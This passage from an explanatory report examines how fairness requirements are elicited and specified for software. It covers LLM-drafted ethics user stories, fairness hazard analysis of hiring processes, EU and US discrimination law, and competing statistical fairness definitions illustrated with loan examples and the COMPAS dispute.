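Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can also draft requirements. Yamani and colleagues built a system of four "agents", which are copies of one model with different instructions. The first agent drafts ethics requirements, in the form of user stories, from an engineer's description of the planned software. The second, a quality checker, criticises their wording until it approves them. The third, an ethics advocate, looks for problems of transparency, fairness and data, and the first agent revises the stories in response. The fourth writes the final version. The researchers limited the exchange to two rounds of criticism, because the agents otherwise kept finding minor faults and adding requirements.

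They compared the output with the 21 requirements from the two interviews and with what the same model produced from a single prompt. The four agents covered 14 of the 21, and so did the single prompt. The paper's conclusion reports 81 per cent for the agents and 75 per cent for the single prompt. These percentages count several generated statements that match the same human requirement as separate successes, but count each missed requirement only once.

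The agents did better at suggesting new requirements, producing 16 relevant ones that appeared in neither the interviews nor the single prompt's output, while the single prompt produced five of its own. Many of the 16 concern encryption, reliability and response times, which have little to do with discrimination, though some require checks for bias.

The researcher who had worked on the Arabic review filter wanted it to ignore expressions whose meaning varies between dialects. Without such a rule, the software could treat an innocent phrase from one region as a sign of fraud. The output from both versions of the model covered fairness across dialects in general terms but did not include this rule. Recognizing the need for it requires knowing how the filter processes text and how people in different places write.

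The model could also make a good suggestion in one run and miss it in another. For example, the single prompt once led it to suggest training videos of signers wearing hijabs and niqabs. This is an excellent suggestion for a sign-language app, since a niqab hides most of the face and facial expression is part of signing. The suggestion did not reliably reappear when the researchers repeated the prompt, and the four agents did not make it. The main comparison used one run per system, so another run might have reversed the small differences. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is old and small by the standards of late 2026. Newer models would probably cover more of the list, but a one-paragraph description of a system still contains no evidence about the people it will affect.

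Yamani and colleagues count the agents' precision as an advantage. The single prompt produced a requirement for encryption, while the agents' requirements named the encryption standard and gave the review site 72 hours to answer an appeal. But such precision can mislead in fairness requirements, because a number in a draft looks like a decision. A busy team may keep the 72 hours even though nobody decided that was right for a small trader whose reviews have vanished. Sometimes the agents left a gap instead. For example, they limited the difference between groups to "Z %". A gap is better because somebody has to choose the number and can later be asked why.

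### Hazards in a workflow

Reviews and user stories concern software, but an unfair outcome may depend just as much on the staff who use it. Fairness Hazard Analysis examines the whole process. It adapts a technique from safety engineering, in which engineers list hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm given certain triggers, before they build anything. Other researchers had already suggested using safety techniques on ethical and social risks, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found that, outside fields such as self-driving cars, most studies discussed only how the techniques might apply.

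The method in *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, by Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, draws on the idea of fairness debt, developed by De Souza Santos and colleagues. It extends the idea of technical debt, in which programmers take a shortcut that will take more work to repair later, to oversights about fairness, which accumulate if nobody deals with them. The eight causes De Souza Santos and colleagues list are developers' own assumptions, incomplete requirements, design choices, historical data, unrepresentative training data, simplifications in the model, inadequate testing, and inequality in society. One cause can lead to another. For example, if nobody asks about part-time workers during elicitation, testers won't check how the software treats them.

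The debt metaphor explains well why addressing fairness early takes less work, but it is misleading about who is harmed by delay. Technical debt slows the company's own work, whereas fairness debt harms rejected applicants from the first day and affects the company only if somebody complains. The company's wish to avoid future problems may therefore not be enough to make it act.

The method has four steps, which analysts repeat as the process changes. Broccia and colleagues demonstrate them on an invented hiring process, using the example of a woman who has taken maternity leave.

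The analysts begin by defining the system. Here, a program called the data ingestor extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions. An AI prescreener ranks the candidates. A human recruiter sees the ranking and the original CVs, and chooses whom to interview. An audit component keeps a log.

Next they ask how each cause of fairness debt might arise in each component. At the data ingestor, they find that CVs reflect past inequality. For example, the program may treat a career break for maternity leave as a lack of experience.

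The analysts then assess the maternity hazard, which could systematically exclude some candidates and spreads because both the prescreener and the recruiter receive the ingestor's output. They rate its impact on a five-point scale from "none" to "critical", and its likelihood on a four-point scale from "rare" to "systemic", which means built into the rules or structure of the process. They judge the hazard to be high in impact and likely to occur. Under the matrix in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026), this combination is a high risk.

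| Likelihood | No impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | None | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | None | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | None | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

Finally, the analysts plan mitigations, which are changes to the process that they can write as requirements. For this hazard, they propose that the ingestor produce a summary of historical inequalities for use in future hiring, and that the prescreener's instructions require it to disregard historical imbalances.

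Neither seems likely to help the woman much. The summary comes too late. The instruction doesn't specify an outcome that a tester could check. It may also have no effect if the ingestor has already converted two years of leave into two fewer years of experience, because the prescreener then receives only the lower number. Requiring the ingestor to record career breaks separately from experience would address the problem where it starts. The four steps help the analysts find the right part of the process, but they don't guarantee a good requirement.

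The analysis found eight hazards in all.

| Component | Hazard | Example | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data ingestor | CVs and job advertisements reflect past inequality | Maternity leave counts as lower experience | High |
| Data ingestor | Incomplete reading of unusual CVs | The program does not recognise foreign degrees | High |
| Data ingestor | Exclusionary job descriptions | "Young and dynamic" | Medium-high |
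| AI prescreener | Unbalanced training data | Most past hires were men | High |
| AI prescreener | Proxies | Higher-ranked universities raise a candidate's score | None |
| AI prescreener | Unexplained rankings | The recruiter sees no reasons for a score | Medium-high |
| Human recruiter | Excessive reliance on the ranking | The recruiter interviews only top-ranked candidates | High |
| Human recruiter | Stereotypes | The recruiter marks down foreign-sounding names | High |

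The rating for proxies is a mistake. The analysts rated the preference for higher-ranked universities as having no impact, and so gave it no mitigation, because the employer intends it. The method allows this so that it can separate unfair bias from differences in treatment that an employer can justify. But intending a criterion does not justify it, and indirect discrimination can occur without any intention to disadvantage anyone. Amazon also meant to favour areas with many Prime members. If graduates of those universities come disproportionately from one ethnic group, the preference has an impact whatever the employer intends. It would be better to rate the effect first and then make the employer argue that the criterion is necessary for the job.

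The ratings are also rough. The analysts rated exclusionary job descriptions as moderate in impact and possible in likelihood, which is a medium risk in the later matrix rather than medium-high. Broccia and colleagues give no detailed guidance on choosing between the levels, leaving that to future research.

Twelve academics gave feedback on the method in two focus groups of six, each lasting about two hours. Seven of them had little or no expertise in fairness. The participants found the method clear and liked its attention to people as well as software, but they wanted a stated definition of fairness for each analysis and help in judging impact and likelihood. One asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" The participants watched a demonstration and did not carry out an analysis, so their approval is better evidence of how well the method was presented than of how well it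 performs in use.

### Two hiring departments

Broccia and colleagues then applied the method to real hiring processes at two organisations: A, an industrial manufacturer with about 2,000 staff, and B, a new school within a Swiss university, with about 150. They interviewed the director responsible for human resources at A and two human resources specialists at B, drew a diagram of each hiring process, and had the interviewees correct the description. Two analysts then independently marked hazards on paper copies and compared what they had marked.

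They found 15 hazards at A, affecting about 27 per cent of the elements in the process, and 14 at B, affecting about 17 per cent. A's diagram has 45 activities and decision points and B's has 70, so the hazards seem to have affected about twelve elements in each. The percentages differ because B's diagram is larger, so A's higher percentage does not mean that A is less fair.

Most of the hazards had nothing to do with AI. At A, internal candidates could get a post without being compared with external candidates, and tired reviewers might judge the last CVs in a pile differently from the first. At B, senior members could dominate a selection committee. A new hazard, and one of the few involving AI, is that if B uses a language model to write interview questions, candidates who practise with the same model may find the questions familiar.

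As with the app reviews, a fairness hazard does not necessarily involve discrimination. Reviewer fatigue can hurt any applicant, but it becomes discriminatory if, for example, the software sorts applications by date and people with caring duties tend to apply late. The published lists hardly mention protected characteristics, so an engineer writing requirements against discrimination would have to recheck the lists to see which group each hazard disadvantages.

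The analysts' notes also allow a rough estimate of how many hazards the method misses. Both analysts spotted seven of the 15 hazards at A and six of the 14 at B, and each of the others was spotted by only one analyst. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two counts, and the same calculation suggests 16 or 17 hazards in each organisation. The true number is probably higher, because two fairness researchers are likely to overlook the same things. Broccia and colleagues recommend mixed teams that include someone unfamiliar with the field. This fits Magalhães and colleagues' argument that diverse teams make fairer software.

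The practitioners accepted most of the hazards but doubted several of the remedies. The director at A called the effect of CV format "super realistic" but rejected a standard application form because it would burden candidates and clash with the company's personal style. She also said that preferring extroverts is legitimate if the job requires one. This may be true of some jobs, but an employer with an unexamined preference would say the same, so the company should have to show which duties require extroversion.

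The specialists at B corrected the analysis more often. The analysts had written that nobody oversaw the process, but one specialist replied that she was in charge of professorial appointments and that none could go ahead without the required signatures. Several other proposed safeguards already existed. The specialists doubted that detailed scoring criteria could capture judgements of quality, and they expected trouble scheduling large committees. They liked the idea of having committee members write down their opinions before a discussion, so that quieter members' views would count. They also thought the analysis had missed the "messy world around these processes", meaning informal arrangements that never appear in a diagram. Favouritism may be most likely in these arrangements, since no procedure requires anyone to explain a decision.

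B's reaction is more informative than A's because its feedback session lasted two hours. The session at A covered 15 hazards and their remedies in 30 minutes, or two minutes for each pair. A may have agreed more readily partly because the discussion was shorter. The study did not test whether any of the remedies changes who gets hired.

It also didn't ask any candidates. All three interviewees run hiring processes, and they may not know how those processes look to candidates. The diagrams show every point at which candidates drop out, so they could help to find people who do know. Organisation A could interview a few candidates whom it rejected on their CVs and a few who did badly in the external personality assessment. People who never saw the advertisement would be harder to find, but the company could ask at a local college or job centre where they look for work.

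## What discrimination law demands of a specification

Some of the concerns that engineers collect are possible breaches of the law, which a company must address. But most discrimination statutes are older than the software they now cover. They set out results that a company such as a bank must avoid, but rarely specify how to build software that avoids them. An engineer, usually with a lawyer's help, therefore has to work out whom the law protects, which decision it covers, what justifications it permits, and what evidence a regulator or court would want.

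Ramadan and colleagues give an example of a requirement that leaves these points open: a loan system must treat applicants fairly regardless of their financial background. They object that "fairly" does not specify a measure and that "financial background" could mean income, employment or address. Read literally, the requirement also forbids lenders from considering income, which they must do to judge whether somebody can repay. Low income is not generally a protected characteristic in law, while ethnicity, which is one, is missing from the requirement.

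The list of protected characteristics depends on the kind of decision being made. European Union directives forbid discrimination based on ethnicity or sex both at work and in the supply of services such as loans. The directives cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work, although many member states go further. An engineer who copies the list from a hiring project into a lending project may therefore include the wrong characteristics.

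It can also be hard to say which software makes the decision. The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" systems, and the law firm William Fry notes that classification depends mainly on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, documentation and advertising. Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness can be high-risk, and so can software that only advises. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that checks job applicants' backgrounds and gives the recruiter a risk score. The engineer should therefore trace where each output goes, including indirect routes such as from the bank's money-laundering score to its credit lines.

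### Justification and proportionality

In EU law, a neutral rule that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Lawyers call this a proportionality test. The person complaining must first establish facts that suggest discrimination. The organisation then has to prove that its rule was justified.

The EU's Court of Justice applied the test to neighbourhoods in 2015, in a case about the Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ. The company had mounted electricity meters six or seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The court accepted the company's stated aim of preventing tampering as legitimate. But it told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether another measure would have worked as well, and whether the benefit outweighed the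 harm to residents, who couldn't read their own meters and were stigmatised by the practice.

Amazon's delivery areas would have raised similar questions in Europe. Controlling costs is probably a legitimate aim, but Amazon would have found it harder to prove that excluding Roxbury was necessary, since it already delivered on every side of the neighborhood.

To meet the test, engineers must record why a program uses each item of data, with evidence that the item serves its purpose and a note of the alternatives. The hypothetical employer that preferred graduates of higher-ranked universities, for example, would need to show that those graduates do the job better and that a short work test would not identify good candidates equally well. Engineers can supply some of this evidence by removing an item and rebuilding the model. If the predictions are almost as accurate and the gap between groups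 shrinks, the company will struggle to show that the item is necessary.

Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, argue that EU discrimination law depends too much on context to reduce easily to a metric. They mention one measure designed with that law in mind, conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups after allowing for a factor that might explain the difference. Someone still has to decide whether that factor is a legitimate explanation, which is usually the point in dispute.

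### The four-fifths rule

American employment law offers a number. Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 21 of the women. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 21 per cent, so

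21% ÷ 30% = 0.70.

This is below 0.80, and the employer should expect questions.

In US law, the 80 per cent rule is a rough guide for spotting cases that deserve attention, so Waller and colleagues overstate it when they write that the law defines a system as unfair if it falls below 80 per cent. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 can still win by showing that its method is related to the job and necessary for the business, unless the applicants identify a less discriminatory method that it refused to adopt. The guidelines also allow smaller differences to count when they are statistically and practically significant, so an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can lose. In a small group of applicants, a single hire can move the ratio across the threshold. The agencies also wrote the rule for employment, so a bank that adopts it for loans is using it outside its intended field.

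The arithmetic has weaknesses of its own. If a program accepts 98 per cent of men and 90 per cent of women, the ratio is a comfortable 0.92, yet the program rejects women five times as often. The ratio can also look acceptable at every stage of a process and poor overall. With three successive stages at 0.85 each, the combined ratio is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61.

The supplier of the first stage could truthfully report that its product passes. A requirement that uses the ratio should therefore specify which outcome it counts and at which stage the tester measures it.

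New York City requires employers to have the same calculation done and to publish a summary of the results. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio" for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate.

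Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the published ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue under another law. The law therefore leads to requirements about record-keeping, and the employer must find a limit on the disparity in another source.

A team that writes 0.80 into its specification must also restrict how programmers reach it. The quickest way is often to give the disadvantaged group a lower pass mark. Waller and colleagues warn that many technical methods for reducing bias change people's results based on a protected characteristic, which UK law forbids except in special cases. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. Changing the criteria for everybody is usually safer, for instance by dropping a question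 that predicts little and disadvantages women.

### The United States after April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began to remove disparate impact from its credit rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

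However, an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, and applicants can still sue employers under it. Private litigation over hiring software has also continued. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a case against Workday, which supplies such software, proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. The law on lending is less certain. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims, but it has never decided whether the general law on credit does too.

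An American employer therefore faces less legal risk from federal agencies than in 2024, but about the same risk from rejected applicants and from states with their own laws. Because hiring software may stay in use through several administrations, it makes sense to base its requirements on the statutes and treat current enforcement policy as temporary.

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which replaced the state's 2024 AI act before it took effect. The 2024 act would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado had seemed likely to go further than any other state. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new act removes the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination. According to another law firm, Davis Polk, it also drops compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

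The remaining duties mostly concern transparency. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that the act covers technology that processes personal data to produce outputs such as predictions, rankings and scores. When these outputs "materially influence" an important decision about a consumer, companies have documentation and transparency duties and the consumer gains certain rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). An engineer could turn these duties and rights into requirements for notices and records, but none of them limits how differently the software may treat two groups. That limit has to come from ordinary discrimination law.

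The act voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving this technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A software supplier and a bank can no longer rely on such clauses to shift the cost of their own discrimination to each other, so both have a reason to agree in writing who will test for disparities and who will act on the results.

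The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The detailed rules were late. The state's Department of Law issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In the draft's covering letter, the department said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in delay, but it is right that an engineer cannot design a system to meet a statement about enforcement priorities.

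### Bias duties in the EU AI Act

The EU has kept the AI Act's duty to look for bias but delayed its start. *Article 10*, the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act's rules on data, requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for possible biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the place and setting where the system will be used. A credit model trained on Danish borrowers may therefore need more data before a bank uses it in Portugal.

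The duty most familiar to a requirements engineer requires providers to have practices for formulating assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". These assumptions are domain properties in Zave and Jackson's sense. Under such a rule, the developers of the American hospital algorithm would have had to state their assumption that cost reflects need, and a doctor might have questioned it.

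Article 10 also specifically covers systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. Lending is an example, because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. If the model wrongly refuses most recent immigrants, its next set of training data will contain few immigrants who repaid, and the error will be hard to detect.

Article 10 requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but the Commission's summary above the legal text omits this qualification. The summary is not binding, and a team that copied it into a specification would have a requirement it could never meet. Article 10 also refers to discrimination prohibited under EU law, which leads back to the proportionality test, but it gives no fairness metric or maximum gap between groups.

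These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the AI Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, Article 10 is law, but no provider has to comply with it yet.

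The duties will apply to a system already in use before the starting date only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could keep using it without complying. Lawyers will probably disagree about whether retraining the model on new data is a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

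The older directives still apply during the delay. An applicant can challenge a discriminatory credit model today, but may find it difficult to get evidence about how it works. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that enforce equality law can ask the authority supervising AI for documents that companies keep under the AI Act, and that authority must obtain them from the company if necessary. Until the high-risk duties begin, there may be few documents to ask for.

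### Testing for bias without collecting sensitive data

Comparing groups depends on records of who belongs to which. EU law requires bias audits of high-risk systems, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits collecting sensitive personal data in most cases. Ramadan and colleagues call this conflict a legal conundrum.

The conflict between data protection and bias testing is limited, because the GDPR's strictest rules cover "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. A bank that already holds applicants' dates of birth can often use them to test for age bias under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Waller and colleagues note that some organisations avoid collecting data on protected characteristics because they misunderstand the law.

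Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally contained an exception for special categories of personal data, open only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a broader exception in a new Article 4a. Companies that use high-risk systems built by others can now rely on it, as can providers and users of other AI systems. It already applies, so that providers can prepare before their duties begin. The exception permits companies outside the original group to test but does not require them to.

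The permission covers only processing that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and all six conditions below apply. The right-hand column gives one way a bank might turn each condition into a specification.

| Condition in Article 4a | Possible specification |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | The team tries such data first and records why it failed |
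| Technical limits on re-use, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Ethnicity sits in a separate store that the scoring program cannot read |
| Strict control and documentation of access | Only named testers can open the store, and the system logs each visit |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Tests run on the bank's own computers |
| Deletion once the team has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The store deletes records automatically and keeps only summary results |
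| Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary | The bank's data-protection records link to the test plan |

The ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to use the kind of independent auditor New York requires, unless the auditor can work from summary figures or the law treats the auditor as part of the bank's own operation. The duty to delete also removes raw data that a court might later want to examine. The team should decide before testing which totals to preserve, because it cannot recalculate them once the data is deleted. It will also need new data when it next changes the model.

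The exception doesn't guarantee that the bank will get the data either, because applicants can decline to state their ethnicity. Those with the most reason to distrust the bank may be the most likely to decline.

### Technical standards on bias

Because Article 10 is general, the EU expects technical standards to supply the detail. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, including prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for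 managing bias.

Developers who want guidance sooner can use two international documents. IEEE 7003, published by the engineering association IEEE in January 2025, sets out a process for the whole life of a system. Developers identify the people the system may affect, check whether the data represent them, assess the risks, watch for changes after release, and record their decisions in a "bias profile". ISO/IEC TS 12791, published in 2024, is more technical. It describes ways to treat unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that classify cases or predict quantities, from setting the first requirements to adjusting the finished model's output. It is a technical specification, a type of document the international standards bodies use for subjects not yet ready for a full standard.

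Neither document specifies how large a gap between groups a bank may accept, and neither creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Both would still help a company show a court what it considered and when. Even the European standard, once finished, will create a presumption of compliance only with the AI Act, so a bank could follow it exactly and still lose a discrimination case if one of its lending criteria is unnecessary.

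## Choosing which definition of fairness the requirement means

Discrimination law rarely specifies which figures a bank must equalise between groups, so the team has to choose. Magalhães and colleagues observe that practitioners often disagree about which notion of fairness applies. Researchers have proposed dozens of notions, and seven of the best known are enough to show what practitioners disagree about.

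### Seven definitions and the judgements behind them

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants. In group A, 60 would repay a loan, and in group B, 30 would. The bank approves 60 people from A, of whom 48 repay, and 30 people from B, of whom 24 repay. It refuses 12 people in A and 6 in B who would have repaid.

Four of the definitions compare rates between groups. In the formulas below, P means a share of people and the bar means "among", so P(approved ∣ A) is the share of group A that the bank approves.

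| Definition | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(approved ∣ A) = P(approved ∣ B) | 60/100 = 60% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Equal opportunity | P(approved ∣ would repay, A) = P(approved ∣ would repay, B) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and also P(approved ∣ would not repay, A) = P(approved ∣ would not repay, B) | 80%, and 12/40 = 30% | 80%, and 6/70 = 8.6% |
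| Predictive parity | P(would repay ∣ approved, A) = P(would repay ∣ approved, B) | 48/60 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |

The bank's true positive rate is its approval rate among applicants who would repay, and its false positive rate is its approval rate among applicants who would not. Its positive predictive value is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates, but the bank approves one group at half the rate of the other, which would also fail the four-fifths rule if that rule covered loans. Someone who chooses this definition judges that the difference in repayment should not affect who gets a loan, perhaps because faulty records exaggerate the difference, or because it results from an injustice that the bank should not pass on. *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions* (Alves, Bernier and colleagues) describes a worldview that supports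 this judgement, called "we're all equal", and an opposing one that accepts the recorded data at face value, called "what you see is what you get". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, thinks demographic parity suits decisions about jobs and university places but is hard to justify when a court is predicting who will reoffend.

The imaginary bank started with equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. This definition reflects the judgement that individuals who deserve a loan should not be disadvantaged by their group's average. It does not limit how the bank treats people who would not repay.

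Equalised odds also requires that people who would not repay have equal chances of getting a loan, so that both kinds of mistake happen at the same rate in the two groups. The bank fails this test because a person in A who would not repay is more than three times as likely to get a loan as a similar person in B. It is hard to say which group is better off, since the loan may help that person or ruin them with debt.

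Predictive parity requires approved applicants to default at the same rate in both groups. This is a natural requirement for a lender, whose losses depend on how many approved applicants default, and it reflects the judgement that fairness means applying the same standard of risk to everybody. But it takes no account of the applicants the bank refuses.

The other three definitions concern individuals. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar people to receive similar treatment. Formally, for any two applicants i and j,

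difference between their decisions ≤ distance between i and j.

Defining the distance between applicants requires a moral judgement about which differences matter. If a gap in someone's borrowing record counts, a recent immigrant is "different" from a long-standing resident with the same income, and the bank may treat them differently. Ramadan and colleagues use a narrower version that requires the same decision for two people whose data differ only in protected characteristics, so a program that never reads those characteristics passes automatically.

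Fairness through unawareness makes that restriction the whole definition:

decision = f(data without protected characteristics).

Fairness through unawareness treats the use of a protected characteristic as the wrong, much as the ban on direct discrimination does. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) describes it as an assumption that a system can be fair if it avoids explicit use of sensitive attributes. This assumption is often false because other attributes act as proxies for the sensitive ones.

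Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of a loan if they had belonged to the other group. For a member of B with other data x,

P(approved if in A ∣ x, B) = P(approved if in B ∣ x, B).

This definition rests on the judgement that nobody should lose a loan because of the group they were born into, even indirectly. Testing for this takes more than changing one field in a form, because a recent immigrant would probably also have a longer borrowing record if she had been born in the country. The analyst therefore needs a causal model of what her origin affects. Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang, in *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that several causal models may fit the same data equally well. Two careful analysts could therefore disagree about whether the same software passes.

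The names of these definitions also cause confusion. Statistical parity, independence and "group fairness" are other names for demographic parity, although many writers use "group fairness" for all definitions that compare groups. Alves and colleagues write at one point that their worked example satisfies predictive parity when they mean predictive equality, another name for equal false positive rates. The example does not satisfy predictive parity, because its predictive values are 75 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women. It is safer to put the formula in the requirement than to rely on the name.

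### Why unequal repayment rates force a choice

The bank achieves equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails equalised odds. Better programming would not necessarily fix this, because the four quantities involved are arithmetically related.

Take a group of n applicants and let p be the share who would repay. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for the predictive value. The bank approves TPR × p × n people who repay. For each of them it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not, which at a predictive value of 0.8 is one for every four. The number of bad loans is therefore

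TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The group contains (1 − p) × n people who would not repay. Dividing by that number gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group A this comes to 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for group B to 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.086. The results differ only because of the first factor, which depends on the share of people in each group who would repay. If p differs between the groups, the bank can equalise any two of the rates, but the third will be unequal.

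| Rates the bank equalises | How it could do so | Rate that is then unequal |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate and predictive value | Keep its present decisions | False positive rate: 30% in A, 8.6% in B |
| True positive rate and false positive rate | In B, approve 21 people who would not repay instead of 6 | Predictive value: 80% in A, 53% in B |
| False positive rate and predictive value | In A, approve about 17 of the present 60, chosen by lottery | True positive rate: 23% in A, 80% in B |

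A requirement that covers only those two rates would permit the lottery in the last row, which would refuse about 34 more people in A who would have repaid, without helping anyone in B.

The conflict disappears only if the same share of each group would repay, or if the bank predicts perfectly and so makes no bad loans in either group. But even a perfect lender would approve 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B, and so fail demographic parity.

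Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a closely related result at about the same time, for risk scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of those colleagues, stresses that these results apply to human decision makers as well as software. A bank would therefore face the same conflict if human officers made its loan decisions.

The value of p is uncertain because a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. The bank can therefore calculate predictive value from its own records but has to estimate the other two rates. This makes predictive parity the easiest of the three to check, but not necessarily the fairest.

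An engineer also cannot remove the conflict by editing the data until the groups look alike. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to give the groups equal base rates, the equivalent of p. The result appeared fair by traditional measures, but they still found a disparity of about 10 per cent when they measured it with data from audit studies.

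### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica claimed that COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, was biased against black defendants. American courts used the program's risk scores, from 1 to 10, to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did, it had rated white people low-risk about twice as often as black people.

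ProPublica was in effect asking for equalised odds. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, and showed that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity because defendants with high-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates whether they were black or white. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated, meaning that each score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups.

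Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 of the defendants and found that both sides had described the data correctly. COMPAS had predictive parity if courts counted scores above 4, or above any higher cut-off, as high-risk, but its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. Some critics had called ProPublica's cut-off of 4 too low and suggested 7, but the imbalance was still large at 7.

In these data, 51 per cent of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants, so p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal predictive values and equal true positive rates, the formula therefore gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who reoffended, which further widened the gap in false positive rates.

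These percentages measure arrests rather than crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people, some of the difference in p reflects policing. Predictive parity would then show only that COMPAS predicts arrests equally well for both groups.

A false positive also means something different here than in lending. An applicant whom the bank wrongly rates creditworthy receives a loan, whereas a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rates high-risk may go to jail. A requirement for "equal false positive rates" copied from one project to the other would therefore protect quite different people.

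Supporters of calibration argue that a risk score should give a judge accurate information, and that whoever uses the score should correct for injustice. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel add that error rates can change even when nobody is treated differently. In the loan example, suppose the bank gets 30 more applicants from B who plainly cannot repay, and refuses them all. The false positive rate in B falls from 6/70 to 6/100, although the bank's standard has not changed.

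This is a good reason to doubt that unequal error rates prove bias, but it does not make their effects harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants receive the longest penalty and low-risk defendants the shortest. For people who would not reoffend, the average difference between the groups is then

(longest − shortest penalty) × difference in false positive rates.

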